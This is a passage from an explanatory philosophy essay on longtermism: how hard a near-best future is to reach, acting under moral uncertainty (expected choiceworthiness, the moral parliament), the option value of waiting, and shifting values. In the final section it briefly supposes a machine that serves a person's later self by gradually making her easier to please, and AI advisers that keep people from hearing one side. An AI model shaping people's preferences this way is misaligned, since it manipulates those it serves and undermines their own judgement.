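The third row assumes that one utopian star system gets halfway to the limit, and that a bad one counts as much as a good one. The view in the fourth row avoids the narrow target but has odd consequences. If millions of galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, so that the total was no better than extinction, adding one utopian star system could make this a very good future. The view may also favour human extinction, because a small chance of immense suffering can outweigh a good that has a low limit.

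A reader, OscarD, suggested a way around the first problem in a discussion of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). He would multiply average welfare by a function of population that levels off as the population grows, so one more happy star system would barely change the overall value. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump but thought it would probably still make early extinction look attractive.

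The argument does not cover people who think some futures, such as a free society and a blissful one, cannot be compared. Those who accept the argument should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitive. Someone who would still refuse the gamble after careful thought may reasonably trust that judgement more than any of the theories in the table, since all of them have consequences that are hard to accept.

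A narrow target would affect what people should work on. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best one. Removing all the risk to survival would then gain 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. He does not conclude that survival matters less, because people may be much worse at improving the distant future than at preventing disasters.

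Carl Shulman made a related objection in the discussion. If value is extremely fragile, correcting one factor still leaves others badly wrong, so more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right together. MacAskill answered that this is true for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. Moorhouse added that people could also try to make the factors more correlated. In the model with five random factors, the expected value is 1/32, or about 3%. If all five always took the same value, it would be 1/6, or about 17%, even though each factor's average would be the same. This favours abilities that help with every moral question at once, such as good public debate, over getting any single answer right.

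Other critics object to what the model omits. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that scores between 0 and 1 leave no room for futures worse than extinction, in which giving humanity more power would do harm. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader accepts that the target is narrow but asks why anyone should aim at it, since Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humanity will hit it. They compare a near-best future to an island, and the reader would rather improve the ship. MacAskill's viatopia largely follows this advice, because it is a state from which people can steer. In the same thread, Moorhouse warns against treating any future that falls short of near-best as worthless, because a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than the present, with real joy in it.

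Even if very few possible outcomes are good, a good one may still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common because engineers aim to build them, although very few ways of shaping metal produce one. But engineers can see whether an aeroplane flies, while a civilisation might have no comparable way to tell that it had missed most of what matters.

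### Averaging over moral theories

Following the moral theory you think most likely works badly when you are unsure which theory is right, as Newberry and Ord (2021) show in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most wellbeing, but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it. Each version gets 9%. If she gives the remaining 10% to egoism, it becomes her most likely theory, and under this rule she should care only about herself.

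She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible, but this ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord describe a diner, Kira, who enjoys pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams do not, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But if killing an animal that matters is much worse than eating a slightly less enjoyable dinner, she should probably order the curry.

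The method that leads to the curry is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option represents how strongly the theory supports choosing it. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies each theory's score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. The scores in this example are invented.

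| Who governs | If total wellbeing matters (50%) | If self-government matters (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, everywhere | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| People, everywhere | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| People on Earth, machines elsewhere | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The compromise wins. If her credence in the first theory rose to 70%, machine government everywhere would score 7.3 and overtake it.

This assumes a point means the same in both columns. A utilitarian might object that the wellbeing of trillions of future beings is at stake, so the first column should be 1,000 times larger. Machine government everywhere would then score about 5,000 and the compromise about 3,500. Machine government would still score highest even if her credence in that theory were only 1%. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a theory that attaches enormous stakes to a decision can determine it even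 if hardly anyone believes the theory. They don't agree on how to decide whether the factor of 1,000 is justified.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on the answer. They compare three utilitarian theories, which differ in whether they limit how good and how bad the future can be, and give each a credence of one third. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of a pleasant "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

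| How to put the three theories on one scale | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the gap between extinction and the best future equal | The cautious plan wins easily, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction |
| Make the typical spread of values equal | The plans are close, with the cautious one slightly ahead |
| Compare the theories in pairs, matching them where they seem to agree | The ambitious plan wins easily |

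In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the first way's scale would have had to give the theory without limits less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects had not changed. This strange result is a good reason to reject the first way, but it does not settle which of the other two is right, and they still conflict.

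### The moral parliament

A moral parliament avoids putting the theories on one scale. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord suggest imagining that the delegates expect a lottery to decide, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with almost no support can't be chosen by chance.

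In the example about who governs, each theory has half the delegates. If both sides vote for their favourite, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from the lottery, so both prefer the compromise at 7. Multiplying the first column by 1,000 doesn't change this, because it gives the utilitarians no more delegates. This protects against fanaticism, but it also means a theory gets no extra delegates when far more really is at stake. Its delegates can only trade votes on lesser matters for votes on the one they care about.

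Newberry and Ord also think the parliament is better at finding compromises, which is true if the delegates dislike risk. But if the compromise scored only 5 for each side, delegates who cared about average results would choose the lottery instead.

Another problem, known from voting theory, is that the parliament's majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can also end up with a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some other series. It could avoid this by deciding everything in a single session, but nobody could work out the result.

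Someone also has to choose the voting rules, which may be as hard as designing an ideal government. In an early statement of the idea, Bostrom (2009) called the parliament only "a kind of metaphor". It is still useful for finding options that no single theory would rank first, such as dividing resources. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. People could divide star systems in the same way, but they could not divide a decision about whether to build superintelligence.

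### What waiting is worth

Both methods combine the decision-maker's current credences. Russell points out that replacing uncertain objectives with their average is legitimate only if no more evidence about the true objective can arrive. If more evidence can arrive, waiting may be better than acting on the average.

Economists worked out the value of waiting in a different setting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but one who builds now cannot restore the wilderness. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain future benefits of two choices, and E stands for the expected value, then the option value of waiting is

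$$E[\max(A, B)] - \max(E[A], E[B])$$

The first term is the expected result of learning which choice is better and then choosing. The second is the expected result of choosing now, based on each choice's average result. The difference is never negative, and it can be positive even for someone who does not dislike risk, provided they learn something and are free to act on it.

Suppose people have to make an irreversible choice between two ends for humanity, exactly one of which is right. They think the first is 60% likely to be right. The right end is worth 100 points and the wrong one 10. Committing to the first end now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 points.

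If they wait, they get evidence that points to the right end 80% of the time. Evidence for the second end raises their credence in it from 40% to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, so they should switch to it. They should therefore follow the evidence either way, which makes waiting worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. The option value is 82 − 64 = 18 points. If waiting adds a risk *q* of losing everything, it is worth 82(1 − *q*), which is more than 64 as long as *q* is below about 22%.

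| Reliability of the evidence | Value of waiting | Added risk that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64 | 0% |
| 70% | 73 | 12% |
| 80% | 82 | 22% |
| 90% | 91 | 30% |
| 100% | 100 | 36% |

Evidence that is only 60% reliable has no value here because it could never justify switching. If the evidence is 80% reliable, an extra risk of 0.5% a year would cancel its advantage in about 49 years, and an extra risk of 0.1% a year would do so in about 248. A long reflection therefore makes sense only once the world is fairly safe.

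The result also depends on how bad the wrong end would be. If it were worth 60 points instead of 10, committing now would be worth 84 and waiting 92, and an added risk of 9% would be enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. So people who think many futures are nearly as good as the best have less reason to wait. MacAskill, who thinks few futures are, says in *Better Futures* that committing today to one vision "would be a great mistake". On his assumptions, the calculation supports him unless waiting is dangerous.

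Someone may doubt that any end is "right" independently of what people think. MacAskill replies that she can replace the "right" end with the one she would prefer after ideal reflection. The 80% then becomes the chance that people who wait will reach the conclusion she would have reached. A chance that high is harder to believe if ideal reflection leads different people to different conclusions.

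The largest assumption is that later choosers will be wiser and free to choose. If they were right only half the time, waiting would be worth 55, less than committing now. Even if they were wise, waiting would be worse if there were more than a 25% chance that a dictator would seize power first and impose the wrong end. This is one reason people who favour waiting also worry about lock-in. Waiting can do harm even if nothing goes wrong, since people may die of diseases that a faster choice would have cured. In the example, waiting is still better if this harm is less than 18 points.

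Finally, the evidence has to arrive whether or not anyone commits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". It is plausible for wild land, because botanists can study a forest while the developer waits. But people might not be able to find out what living under machine government is like without trying it.

### Ends that change as people pursue them

The American philosopher John Dewey thought we can judge an end only together with its means and consequences, and should revise it as we learn about them, rather than settle the end first and then look for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this with Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find that the roasted pigs taste delicious, and people start burning down houses whenever they want pork. The story is absurd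 because they treat eating pork as a fixed end, regardless of what they destroy to get it. A country that pursues abundance through automation might discover that its people miss being needed, and change its idea of what abundance is for.

This works if the person who revises the end can compare the old life with the new. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people always can. Some choices, such as having a first child, can teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and also change what she cares about. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but they are judging as vampires. Paul suggests that a person can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover the new life, instead of trying to predict how much she will enjoy it.

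An individual may choose to merge her own mind with a machine, but a government that did this to its citizens would be choosing for everyone. It could let volunteers go first. Their reports would be useful evidence about pain or memory loss, but much weaker evidence that the change was good, because the change might have made them approve of it.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes a more gradual kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music course because she wants to love music she now finds dull. She cannot yet appreciate its full value, but she sees enough to know that she is missing something, and she works to see more. Her later taste is partly her own achievement. A society could similarly try to become a better judge of what matters before it can say what it will conclude. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that he is learning to see something valuable.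 Callard's account fits how both experiences feel, so we need some other way to tell them apart.

A goal can also lose its meaning without anyone's values changing. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an artificial agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc argues that the agent needs a definite procedure for resolving this before it can make plans.

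People can face the same problem. OpenAI's leaders want humans to remain in control of the future, and today everyone knows roughly who the humans are. Suppose that engineers learn to copy brains into computers, join several minds together and replace neurons one at a time with chips. "Humans remain in control" might then have no definite meaning for a parliament of such beings. Its members could keep the word "human" for people with biological bodies, or extend it to anything with human memories, and the two readings might give power to entirely different groups. More facts about brains would not settle which reading preserves the original goal, so somebody would have to decide what had mattered about being human.

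### Whose later judgement should count

Russell raises this question for a machine that tries to satisfy one person's preferences. Preferences change, so should the machine serve the person as she was in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two? A machine that serves her later self could succeed by gradually making her easier to please, while one that serves only her earlier self will hold her to wishes she may have outgrown for good reasons.

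The same choice divides people who think about the end game. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse distinguishes those who want the future to keep recognisably human values from those who think a great future must differ radically from us, perhaps with different beings in charge. The first group would consider a civilisation of contented machines a failure if it had forgotten human concerns. The second might say that we are no better placed to judge those machines than a medieval bishop would be to judge us.

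When present and future judgements differ, it seems more promising to look at how the judgement changed than to favour either one because of its date. Later people usually know more, but their rulers may have designed their preferences. People who give up a belief after hearing the arguments on both sides deserve more trust than people whose AI advisers never let them hear one side. This test would exclude many kinds of manipulation without requiring anyone to know the right answer. It helps less with upbringing, since every generation shapes its children before they can weigh arguments, and we do not usually call that manipulation.

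Institutions could also avoid letting either generation decide alone. A constitution might require voters to approve any irreversible step twice, 30 years apart, and forbid governments to select or train the second group of voters to agree. This would let people today block steps they find abhorrent, while still letting the next generation block steps their parents had misjudged. However, the rule would favour the status quo, and delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to people who die of a curable disease during those 30 years.
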